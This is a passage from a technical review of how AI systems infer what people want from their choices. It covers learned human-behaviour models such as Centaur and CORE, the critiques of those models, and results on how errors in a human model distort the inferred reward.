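| Learned beliefs (Reddy and colleagues) | Boltzmann choice, discount factor, rewards in the training tasks | The person's beliefs about what actions do | Runs IRL with the learned beliefs | Reward recovery in simulation; game performance of 12 assisted people |
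| Boltzmann policy distribution (Laidlaw and Dragan) | The reward and a prior that favours better policies | The person's habits, from a few minutes of play | Possible by inverting the model, but untested | Prediction of human play; teamwork with a clone |
| Attention-aware inverse planning (Banerjee and colleagues) | The reward, optimal planning with noticed objects, a list of possible biases | The strength of each bias | It doesn't; the reward is known | Recovery of biases in simulated drivers |
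| SC-AIRL (Kim and colleagues) | One reward function for all depths, a short list of depths | The reward, a policy for each depth, the router | Learns it by adversarial training | Prediction of 99 people's actions; agreement with standard AIRL's reward |

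## Models trained on large collections of human choices

Each learned model described so far covers one kind of task, such as crossing a road or building a house, and researchers have to record people again for each new task. They could instead train a single model on records from many experiments, hoping that it will also predict what people do in situations nobody recorded. In many psychology experiments, people earn points or money under rules that the researchers set, so the records show how choices change with the rewards, which a reward-conditioned policy has to learn.

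### From gambles to whole experiments

The first large collections covered choices between gambles. A neural network needs many noisy human choices before it predicts better than a psychologist's formula. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, reduced that need by training networks first on choices simulated with an existing psychological model and then on a small set of real ones. The networks' predictions start close to the model's, and the second stage changes them where the human data differ. These networks beat the previous best predictions on two standard datasets. Algorithm 2 in the grid experiment also trained first on simulated choices, but it simulated them with an optimal planner instead of a model that already had biases.

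Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) fit networks to about 13,000 choice problems. They specified parts of a theory by hand and had the networks learn the rest. Oh and Gobet review this work in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) and report that a network captured regularities that none of the 21 existing theories captured. The network also recovered the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before.

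The networks also showed that the value people put on an option depends on what else is on offer, in ways no theory had formalised. This complicates reward inference, which assumes that the meal has a single value θ. If θ changes when a cake replaces the snack, the observer has to decide whether the change is a mistake or part of what the person wants.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Its model, Centaur, starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters that had already learned to predict the next word of ordinary text. The researchers trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The experiments include gambles, memory tests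 and slot-machine games in which people must learn which machine pays best.

For each participant, the researchers wrote out the whole session in English, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they got for it. Training then minimises

−Σ log p(cₜ | instructions, earlier choices and outcomes, what the person sees now)

where cₜ is the person's choice on trial t. Only the choices count towards this error, so the model learns to predict people and not the experimenters' prose.

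Binz and colleagues left the model's 70 billion parameters fixed, because adjusting them all would have taken a lot of computation. They instead trained a small correction to each of the main weight matrices. Each correction is the product of a tall matrix with 8 columns and a wide one with 8 rows, so for a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The corrections make the model 0.15 percent larger, and training took about five days on one processor.

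Centaur is a behaviour clone that also takes as input a description of what the person stands to gain. If changing that description changes its predictions as it changes people's choices, Centaur is a reward-conditioned policy, and an observer can invert it to infer what a person wants from their choices. Otherwise it is only a behaviour clone, even if its predictions are accurate.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per response, in nats.

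| Test | Centaur | Llama, not trained on choices | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with three machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

On familiar experiments, Centaur typically gave 64 percent probability to the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for the psychologists' models, and it beat the specialised model in all but one experiment. Part of this lead comes from the researchers using the same parameters for all participants when they fitted the psychologists' models, while Centaur can adapt to each person based on what they did earlier in the session. Psychologists usually fit a model to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the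 Mind*. In the three-machine game, the specialised model was also at a disadvantage because its parameters came from a two-machine game.

An accurate black box can help researchers write better models by hand. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Binz and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the records and propose a rule: count the positive ratings, and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This explained the choices better than three existing rules but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters). The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. Here people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted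 average of its two parts lowered the misfit to 71.7. Somebody could read and question the resulting short formula, and use it as the planner in reward inference.

### Chatbots predict people worse than their base models

Most people who use a language model to stand in for a person use an ordinary assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that is wise. It uses Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. The study compares *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that have gone through *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, reason step by step or handle images.

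Post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. These effects are small but not trivial, since Centaur's advantage over Llama on Psych-101 was only 0.20 on the same scale. The gap is also growing. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

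Assistants' most likely answers match people's less often than base models' do, so the gap can't be explained only by assistants giving more predictable answers than people. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases from text and that training for correct answers overwrites them. Further training need not have this effect. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did on experiments that were not in its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

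They also tested *personas*, the popular practice of telling a model whom to imitate. Before each session, they added an interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. The effect on predictions for individuals ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was about as small in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter.

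That is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a particular user by describing them. It is weaker evidence about descriptions of goals, because payoffs predict which slot machine someone will try next much better than nationality does.

### How much size buys

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. On familiar experiments, the errors of the eight models they compared most closely ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537 nats, and Centaur's error was 0.524 when they reran it. Training on human choices improved predictions about ten times as much as making the model larger, though each doubling of the data helped less than the one before.

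They then tested the models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that none of them had trained on. The errors of the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models were clearly better. The best model without any training on choices, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 0.869. Only three of the fourteen beat it, all of them Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training on choices still helped, since each of the eight did better on average than the same model without that training. But a small model trained on human choices often did worse in a new experiment than a large model trained only on text.

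Centaur's place in this ranking depends on the measure. Its average error over the 18 experiments, 0.82, is slightly worse than that of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, but much of that error comes from three experiments that require numerical answers. On the other 15, fairly small models do nearly as well as Centaur, which captured 46 percent of the available information, compared with 45 percent for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 43 percent for the 4-billion-parameter one. For reward inference, results on new experiments matter more than results on familiar ones, because an observer has to predict how people would behave under goals that no experiment gave them.

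### A much smaller model

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, took the opposite route and built a model called CORE from a few established principles of memory and learning. It has 452,608 parameters, about one for every 150,000 in Centaur. CORE reads the session as a string of speech sounds and passes them through six layers, each with its own memory. At every step, a layer updates its memory matrix H by

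Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ diag(αₜ) + diag(βₜ) vₜ kₜᵀ, where vₜ = xₜ − Hₜ₋₁ diag(αₜ) kₜ

Here xₜ is the current input and kₜ is the key under which the layer stores it. α sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps and β is a learning rate, and both depend on the context. The layer stores v, the difference between the input and what its memory predicted. Roughly, if a slot machine has always paid 10 points, another 10 adds almost nothing to memory, but a payment of 50 adds much more.

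Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7.0 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201 and tested it on 597,873 choices by other participants. Its total negative log-likelihood was 262,572 (0.44 nats per choice), compared with 389,151 (0.65 nats per choice) for Centaur.

The comparison is uneven because CORE had trained on other participants in every tested experiment. Centaur had trained on more choices overall, but only on those in Psych-101, which lacks some of these experiments, and Binz and Schulz don't report retraining it. A better comparison is with the Transformer, the standard design behind language models, that they trained from scratch on the same data as CORE, with the same number and width of layers. It scored 329,043, or 0.55 nats per choice, and did worse than CORE in all 62 studies. The Transformer split up its text differently, but that probably explains little of the gap,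 since CORE's total rose by only about 7,000 when it used the same method. So CORE's structure does seem to help, but we don't know whether CORE would do better than a Centaur trained on the same experiments.

When CORE was run as a simulated participant, its choices reproduced 50 of the 67 effects reported in the original studies.

| Kind of experiment | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
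| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 |

In six of the misses, the effect went in the right direction but was not statistically significant, and some of those effects are fragile in people too. Two other weaknesses matter more for inferring rewards. CORE has no mechanism for planning, and it failed to reproduce the usual sign of planning ahead in one of three experiments designed to detect it. It was also trained only on transcripts of experiments. If a transcript said that the points would go to a charity for stray dogs, CORE would have no information about why anyone might care, whereas a model built on Llama might.

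### Task or habit

People repeat themselves, so a program can often guess someone's next choice from their previous ones without knowing what the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even without a description of the task, and that on other tasks it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

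Liu and Ding (2025) ran a related test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four when they removed the instructions, and also when they gave it a false instruction to always answer J. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

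Their results support a weaker conclusion. Removing the instructions still leaves a lot of information. In one of the four tasks, for example, people decide whether to plant trees. Each trial describes the tree and what planting it would have earned, so a reader could work out the task. The false instruction is a poor test of a program designed to predict people, because the record shows the participant pressing other keys, and a good predictor should conclude that this person isn't following the instruction. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the full text than with any altered version, so it does use the text. The sequence-only result is the most troubling, although it depends partly on how weak the psychologists' models were on those tasks.

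Oh and Gobet ran a broader version, with eight of their own models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives when they remove part of the text:

R = (ln k − error with text removed) / (ln k − error with full text)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the error from guessing at random.

| What the model could read | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
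| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The layout of each trial and the choices, with vague words such as "some points" in place of the details | −12% |
| Only the choices and a list of the options | −26% |

On this evidence, the models depend heavily on what participants saw and what they earned. Oh and Gobet found that choice history alone was not enough on average, though it was on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined.

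A model that guessed at random would score zero. These models scored below zero, so they were making confident wrong predictions about a kind of text that was absent from their training data. The test therefore shows that they fail without the details, but it doesn't show how well a model could predict from choice history if it were trained to do so. Training a separate model on the choices alone would answer that. Oh and Gobet also didn't run these tests on Centaur itself, although their models used the same data and nearly the same training method.

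Their second test avoids this problem by shuffling the order of earlier trials without removing anything. In an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order carries no information, and the models' predictions barely changed. In an experiment on choices between sooner and later payments, each offer depends on the previous answer, and the predictions did change. A model that had learned the structure of the two tasks would behave this way, but one task of each kind is a small sample.

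Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose language models fit people's behaviour about as well as Centaur on one planning task when they could look up a description of the task. Orr, Cranford and colleagues note in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that nobody has given people the written versions of the experiments that Centaur reads, so people and Centaur were never doing the same thing. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), they add that Centaur performs only one task, which is to read the start of a story about a participant and predict how it continues.

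That may well disqualify Centaur as a theory of cognition, but it isn't an objection to using the model for reward inference, because an observer also sees a person's behaviour from outside. The observer needs the model's predictions to change in the right way when the person wants something else.

### Acting without a human to follow

All the prediction scores above come from models that are given the real person's choices so far. Namazova and colleagues explain why this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often, and halfway through they swap. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right on most trials, because people switch only about once. If the program played by itself, it would stay with the first machine to the end.

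They ran Centaur on its own choices in this game, and it reacted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training switched more convincingly, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. The recorded choices in this test came from a simulated learner, but Namazova and colleagues found a similar problem with human data from the *horizon task*, in which people have either one or six choices left between two machines. People with six choices left explore more because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted the next choice about as well as the specialised model, but it did not show this difference when it played alone.

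Binz and colleagues had used the same task as evidence in Centaur's favour. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Both findings can be right, because a player can earn a human-like total without changing its behaviour when people do. Comparing behaviour with one and six choices remaining is the more useful test for reward inference, since it measures how behaviour responds to a change in what there is to gain.

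Simulated participants can be useful despite these faults. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built psychological theories from fifty experiments in which Centaur simulated the participants. The researchers compared these theories with data from ten experiments on real people and found that such theories can also apply to humans.

### Working backwards to a goal

In principle, an observer could infer rewards from a model like Centaur without retraining it. The observer writes several versions of the session that differ only in the goal or payoffs they describe and keeps the person's choices the same in each. The model then supplies the probability of those choices in every version, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

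p(θ | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(θ) × Π p(cₜ | text describing θ, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

Suppose an observer thinks a meal is equally likely to be worth 4 or 16 to the person with a discount factor of 0.5. That person would wait for the meal 38 percent of the time if it were worth 4, and 73 percent of the time if it were worth 16. The observer sees them wait 4 times out of 10. A model that has learned how waiting depends on the meal's value then assigns a 92 percent probability to the meal being worth 4.

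Suppose we replace it with a program that looks only at past choices. After n choices, w of them for the meal, the program predicts another wait with probability (w + 1)/(n + 2). Its prediction is the same whatever the text says the meal is worth, so the odds stay at 50-50. Yet over 100 choices by someone with θ = 4, its average error would be about 0.68 nats, against 0.66 for the correct model. The two would score almost the same in a test on new participants, and the history-only program would do just as well on people with other values of θ. The argument about shortcuts matters so much here because a shortcut that barely worsens prediction can remove everything the observer wanted to know.

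Oh and Gobet's results are mildly encouraging on this point, since their models clearly use the details of stimuli and payoffs. But the instructions accounted for only 12.5 percent of the performance the models lost when everything except the choices was removed. If a goal appears only in the instructions, as in "try to finish quickly" or "avoid the red cards", changing it might have little effect on the predictions. This could reflect the training data, because if nearly every experiment asks people to earn as many points as they can, learning to use that instruction would do little to improve a model's predictions.

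The predictions also have to be right for goals that nobody has tested. Oh and Gobet warn that it is unknown whether such models work for outcomes more extreme than any in Psych-101. Researchers tested Centaur and CORE by scoring their predictions of choices from held-out participants or experiments. A more direct test would hold out goals. Researchers could train a model on sessions with some payoffs, use the model to infer the payoffs in the remaining sessions from the choices alone, and check the answers against the experimenters' records.

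The same method already exists for speech. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), a robot keeps a list of goals a person might have. A language model calculates how likely someone with each goal would be to say what the person said, and the robot updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule. For example, someone who wants cake is more likely to say "I want a cake" than someone who wants noodles. *Language and Experience* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 70B in a similar way to infer what a speaker believes about the rules of a game. If the speaker shouts to avoid yellow, they probably think yellow is deadly.

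*Language and Experience* acknowledges that the language model does not model human speakers accurately, but argues that only relative likelihoods matter. If the model makes a sentence ten times too unlikely under every hypothesis, the error cancels. This defence is weaker for choices between a few options, because their probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives waiting half its true probability, whatever the meal is worth. The error cancels if the person waits, but not if they take the snack. In that case, the correct model would raise the probability of θ = 4 from 50 to 70 percent, but the faulty one raises it only to 56 percent.

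A language model could also play the user while an assistant is in training. Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed assistance games as a way to train language-model assistants, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant already plans with a simulated user of this kind. The simulated user has to make its own choices, as Centaur did in the slot-machine games, so predicting a person's next choice well is not enough. An ordinary chatbot would be convenient for this role, but Binz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human-like biases tended to disappear from newer, more heavily post-trained models. An assistant trained with such a user would rarely encounter the mistakes it must learn to distinguish from preferences.

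## How errors in the human model pass into the inferred reward

Every human model is wrong to some degree, including learned ones. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers can manage the remaining errors if a mostly accurate model always gives a mostly accurate reward. But if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, the problem may be insurmountable in practice.

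The person choosing between the snack and the meal has a discount factor of 0.5 and values the meal at 4. Suppose an observer estimates the discount factor as 0.55. If the observer knew the meal's true value, they would expect the person to wait 41.7 percent of the time, but the person actually waits 37.8 percent of the time. The KL divergence between the two is about 0.003 nats per choice, so even an observer who knew the meal's value would need to watch about 900 choices before the evidence favoured 0.5 over 0.55 by 20 to 1. An observer who doesn't know the meal's value, θ, and assumes a discount factor of 0.55 would solve 0.166 × θ − 1 = −0.5 and get θ = 3, a quarter too low.

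The error in the inferred reward is much larger than the error in the predictions because the person's choices respond only weakly to the value of the meal. At θ = 4, another point of value raises the chance of waiting by only 3 percentage points. If the meal were six steps away, the choices would respond even less. The same mistake about discounting would then worsen the predictions by only 0.0002 nats, less than before, but the observer would infer a less accurate reward, θ = 2.3.

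### When a small error does limited harm

Hong and colleagues showed that a small KL divergence between a person's true policy and the assumed model does not, in general, guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. Their result applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any recording and any assumed model, they construct a person who behaves as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward the person strongly favours actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones. Narrowing the intervals can make the KL divergence as small as you like, in every state and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward can still be more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

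In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer uses the choice to infer θ, which determines the reward for each number. High numbers give more reward if θ is near 1, and low numbers give more if θ is near 0. The person picks 1, so the observer infers that θ is near 1. But θ is actually near 0, and the person picked 1 because they greatly overestimate the reward for a narrow range of numbers near 1.

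Nobody is likely to meet such a person. The bias has to sit exactly on the recorded actions, and the intervals contain so little probability that the person would hardly ever produce the recording. Hong and colleagues draw the same conclusion and look for a condition that excludes these cases. They require the logarithm of each action's probability to be *strongly concave* in the reward parameters, which means that for some constant c > 0 and any two parameter values θ and θ′,

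log π(a|s, θ′) ≤ log π(a|s, θ) + ∇log π(a|s, θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. (The paper prints θ − θ′ in the middle term, which is a sign error.) In words, if you plot an action's log-probability against θ, the curve has to bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. It can't have straight or flat stretches. If both the true policy and the assumed model satisfy this, then

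expected ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(true policy ‖ assumed model)

where θ̂ is the inferred reward and θ* the true one. The KL divergence is an average over the states the person visits, calculated at the true reward.

With unlimited data, the inferred reward is the one that minimises the assumed model's prediction error. At the true reward, this error exceeds the lowest possible error by exactly the KL divergence between the human's actual behaviour and the model's predictions, so the inferred reward can reduce the error by at most that amount. If the error is strongly convex in the reward with constant c, a reward at distance x from the best-fitting one has an error at least (c/2)x² higher. The squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

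For the snack and the meal, the curvature is the square of the discount weight times p(1 − p), where p is the chance of waiting. Suppose the meal is worth between 0 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.5, the weight is 1/8 and p(1 − p) is at least 0.197, so the curvature is at least c = 0.197/64 = 0.0031. The model with a discount factor of 0.55 has a larger c, so 0.0031 works for both. The squared error is then at most 2 × 0.0033/0.0031, or about 2.1, so the inferred value is off by at most 1.5. The actual error is 1. The bound is less useful if the observer has to consider meals worth up to 40, because people wait for a very good meal nearly every time, however good it is. The value of c then falls to about 0.0001, and the bound allows an error of 8.

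### How often the condition holds

Hong and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect the condition to hold. Improving the chocolate won't make someone who already prefers it to vanilla switch to vanilla. But they also give a counterexample, a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between, so the probability of going up falls and then rises again as θ increases.

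A more common obstacle is the number of reward parameters. If a state offers two actions, an observer can learn only one number from behaviour there, the odds between them. With two reward parameters, the observer could change both without changing the odds, and in that direction the two log-probabilities can't both bend downwards. In general, the condition requires every state to have more actions than there are reward parameters, which rules out a separate reward for each cell of a large grid. The short argument above has a milder requirement, that the curve bends on average over the states a person visits. Hong and colleagues suspect that a weaker assumption would be enough.

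They also prove that the KL divergence itself shrinks with the size of the mistake. If the person discounts at γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With 4 as the largest reward, this bound allows a divergence of up to 3.6 nats in the example, about a thousand times the actual value. The bound proves that the divergence goes to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it is no use as an estimate.

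### Tests with simulated people and a clone

Hong and colleagues tested how error in the human model affects error in the inferred reward, using three small grids with lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 percent of the time. The simulated people either underestimated that chance or discounted future rewards too steeply, while the observer assumed they were noisily optimal and inferred the value of the goal from their behaviour. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew with the KL divergence between the people's actual behaviour and the behaviour the observer's model predicted, but less than proportionally. The KL divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did, because the same bias changed behaviour more in some grids than in others.

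The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing site. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines would push the lander sideways or had not finished learning the game.

To test a more realistic bias, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing with simpler controls, then trained a clone on all the recordings and treated it as the true human. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's model followed the clone with probability α and a nearly optimal policy otherwise. As α rose, the KL divergence and the reward error both fell, with no sign that a small model error could ruin the inference.

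This is decent evidence that the adversarial construction doesn't describe ordinary human mistakes. But the clone produced the behaviour and was also the end point of the observer's model, so at α = 1 the model was correct by definition. Researchers who improve a model of real people don't know the correct model, so they can't move straight towards it. The test also can't reveal reward errors caused by differences between the clone and the ten players. And each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, which makes strong concavity much easier to satisfy.

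### Why Skalse and Abate reach the opposite conclusion

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They disagree with Hong and colleagues partly about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the true and inferred parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still make opposite behaviour optimal. Suppose the snack is worth 0 and the meal is worth either 0.01 or −0.01. The person waits 50.03 percent of the time in one case and 49.97 percent in the other, so almost any error in the model could make an observer confuse the two cases.

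The STARC distance between two reward functions ignores differences that don't affect how they rank policies in a given environment, such as scale and potential shaping. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. A human model whose predictions change continuously with the reward can't guarantee a STARC distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards if the observed policy differs even slightly from the predicted one. Boltzmann rationality is one such model. Excluding reward functions with small values doesn't help, because large rewards can cancel out and leave the person almost indifferent.

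This result is less alarming than it sounds because STARC ignores scale. Someone who values the meal at −0.01 loses very little if an assistant waits for it, but STARC counts this as the largest possible error.

The result about discounting is more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance can be 0.5 or more. A nearly correct discount factor therefore does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supposed that it would.

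The proof uses potential shaping. Suppose the observer in the snack and meal example also allows for a reward u for joining the queue. With an assumed discount factor of 0.55, any u and θ that satisfy u + 0.166 × θ = 0.5 explain the person's behaviour. Two such pairs are u = 0 with θ = 3, and u = 10 with θ = −57. At the person's real discount factor, the second pair makes waiting worth 10 − 57/8 = 2.9, more than the snack, although the person ranks the snack higher. If the assumed and real discount factors were closer together, a larger u would produce the same reversal.

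Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about how the world works. In one of their examples, a person moves around a slippery grid where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up, or diagonally down. One reward function could give 1 for all three outcomes, and another could give −1 for going straight and 2 for either diagonal. The average reward is 1 in both cases, so nobody could tell the two functions apart by watching the person. On a grid that isn't slippery, however, a step to the right always goes straight, so its reward is 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

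### How both results can be true

Hong and colleagues assume that an observer with the correct human model would find a single best-fitting reward. When both u and θ are unknown, many rewards fit equally well, so c is zero and their theorem doesn't apply. Skalse and Abate point out that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward fails in most real cases, and they criticise strong concavity as opaque and largely unexamined.

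The two papers also measure errors in the human model differently. Skalse and Abate's result concerns a small error in a parameter, while the bound concerns a small error in predictions. A person who loses 10 by joining the queue and values the meal at 84 also waits 37.8 percent of the time, because −10 + 84/8 = 0.5. An observer who knows these rewards but assumes a discount factor of 0.55 expects this person to wait 95 percent of the time. The mistake about discounting is the same as before, but the KL divergence is 1.24 nats instead of 0.003, so the bound correctly allows a larger error in the reward.

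Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so a single misleading pair breaks it. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case standard and that restricting the possible rewards could remove the misleading pairs, as long as the true reward remains among them. For example, an observer who can assume that joining a queue has no reward of its own infers θ = 3, which is wrong but usable.

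Some large errors in the human model do no harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the correct best policies if the real person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. If the observer ignores discounting, the impatient person doesn't meet this condition, because they choose the snack more often than the meal.

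A wrong value of β is also harmless by Skalse and Abate's standard, because it doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. But the ranking can easily become wrong if the inferred reward is used with a different discount factor. Suppose an observer knows that the person's discount factor is 0.5 and that the snack is worth 1, but thinks that β is 0.5 when it is 1. The observer infers that the meal is worth nothing. With the person's own discounting, the snack comes first under both the true and the inferred reward, so the ranking is correct. But an assistant that discounted less, to correct the person's impatience, would still take the snack every time.

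### Using the reward somewhere else

New environments make errors harder to limit. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters partly because they can't bound how well a machine will perform with the inferred reward. For any small disagreement between two reward functions, some environment amplifies it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that none of the standard human models, even when correct, can guarantee the right policies in a new environment. In the example, an assistant that has inferred θ = 3 still chooses the meal over the snack. If someone then offers the person a dish worth 3.5 in place of the meal, the assistant wrongly accepts.

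An observer could try to be cautious by keeping a probability distribution over rewards. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) recommends this for questions that the data leave open, such as whether more of a good thing is still good. Keeping a distribution doesn't help with systematic bias, because more data makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer. After 10,000 choices, a Bayesian observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.55 would put the meal's value at 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which practically rules out 4. Dragan expects the worst consequences when a capable system pursues a wrongly inferred reward in conditions that differ from training, for example over a longer period or with new actions available.

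### Mistakes about options, knowledge and plans

Besides discounting, an observer can be wrong about what people can do, what they know and what they are planning, as Steinhardt and Evans describe in a 2017 post. An observer who wrongly thinks a person could have taken an action may conclude that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. Deciding what counts as an action also involves assumptions. If a pilot reflexively hits back at an attacker, a program that labels this as an ordinary choice treats it as evidence of what the pilot values.

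Mistakes about what a person knows are probably more common. If someone walks to a cafe for a drink without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes they knew might infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an observer who assumes they remember them might infer that they enjoy resetting them. An observer can correct such errors by finding out what the person believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a person judging code misses a security flaw, but an observer who knows the person's belief model can still infer the right values.

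Steinhardt and Evans showed how a mistake about planning can affect the inferred reward by simulating someone who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a program that assumed noisy optimality assigned a very high probability to the person not caring enough about the task to do it. When the person finished it on the ninth day, the program treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly its original value. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

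Long plans also make prediction a poor test of a model. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work, and which gives it a probability of 99 percent every day, has a total error of 5.6 nats, most of it from the last day. A model that includes the plan but gives the right action a probability of only 94 percent each day has a total error of 6.2 nats. The first model has the lower error, although it explains the behaviour worse and wrongly predicts that the person would ignore a shortcut to the goal. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most on the reward, such as the one for day 100.

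Longer and more complete records of each person would help, but researchers usually have short records of many people. The long records that do exist tend to be incomplete. For example, a website's records might cover months of a person's studying but not include the fact that they passed the exam.

Some errors would remain even with perfect data. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment were available. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts this behaviour correctly. The impossibility theorem about planners and rewards implies that an observer who rejects that model needs a reason other than Bob's behaviour to think that addiction isn't a preference.

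### Which wrong options do the most harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies mistakes about which options a person was choosing between. In its opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the more expensive pack, which has flashy packaging and fewer peanuts, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

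Simulated people demonstrated routes across grids with lava, always picking the best route they could think of. The robot inferred the reward from that route, but assumed a different set of possible routes from the one the person had considered. The table shows how much less reward this robot earned than one that knew the person's real options. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

| Routes the robot thinks the person considered | Could the person choose the best route? | Average loss |
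|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

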